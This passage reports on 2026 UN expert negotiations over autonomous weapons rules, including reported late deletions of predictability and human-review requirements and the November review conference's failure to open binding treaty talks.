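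By late summer the negotiators were also discussing a more explicit requirement that weapons operate predictably and reliably. The ICRC (2026) said weapons must be "adequately predictable and reliable" for meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep provisions on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems. The experts reached consensus on 4 September. Segye Ilbo, citing the Washington Post's unnamed sources, reports that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during roughly the last 15 hours, and that the requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for human review of targets chosen by AI disappeared.

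The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the Post's questions. In a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. This supports the claim of late deletions, but Austria named neither the paragraphs nor the delegations. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The agreed text therefore kept some form of foresight, even if it lost the stronger wording. The chair mentioned no special treatment for existing defences.

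States also disagree about what the text is for. Austria wanted it to be the basis for treaty negotiations. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and judgment create no new legal standard, do not require constant human control, and should not lead to a binding instrument.

The convention's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 did not settle that disagreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules, but the proposal failed, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument.

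Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. But a single member can block a decision under the convention. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and are due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding.
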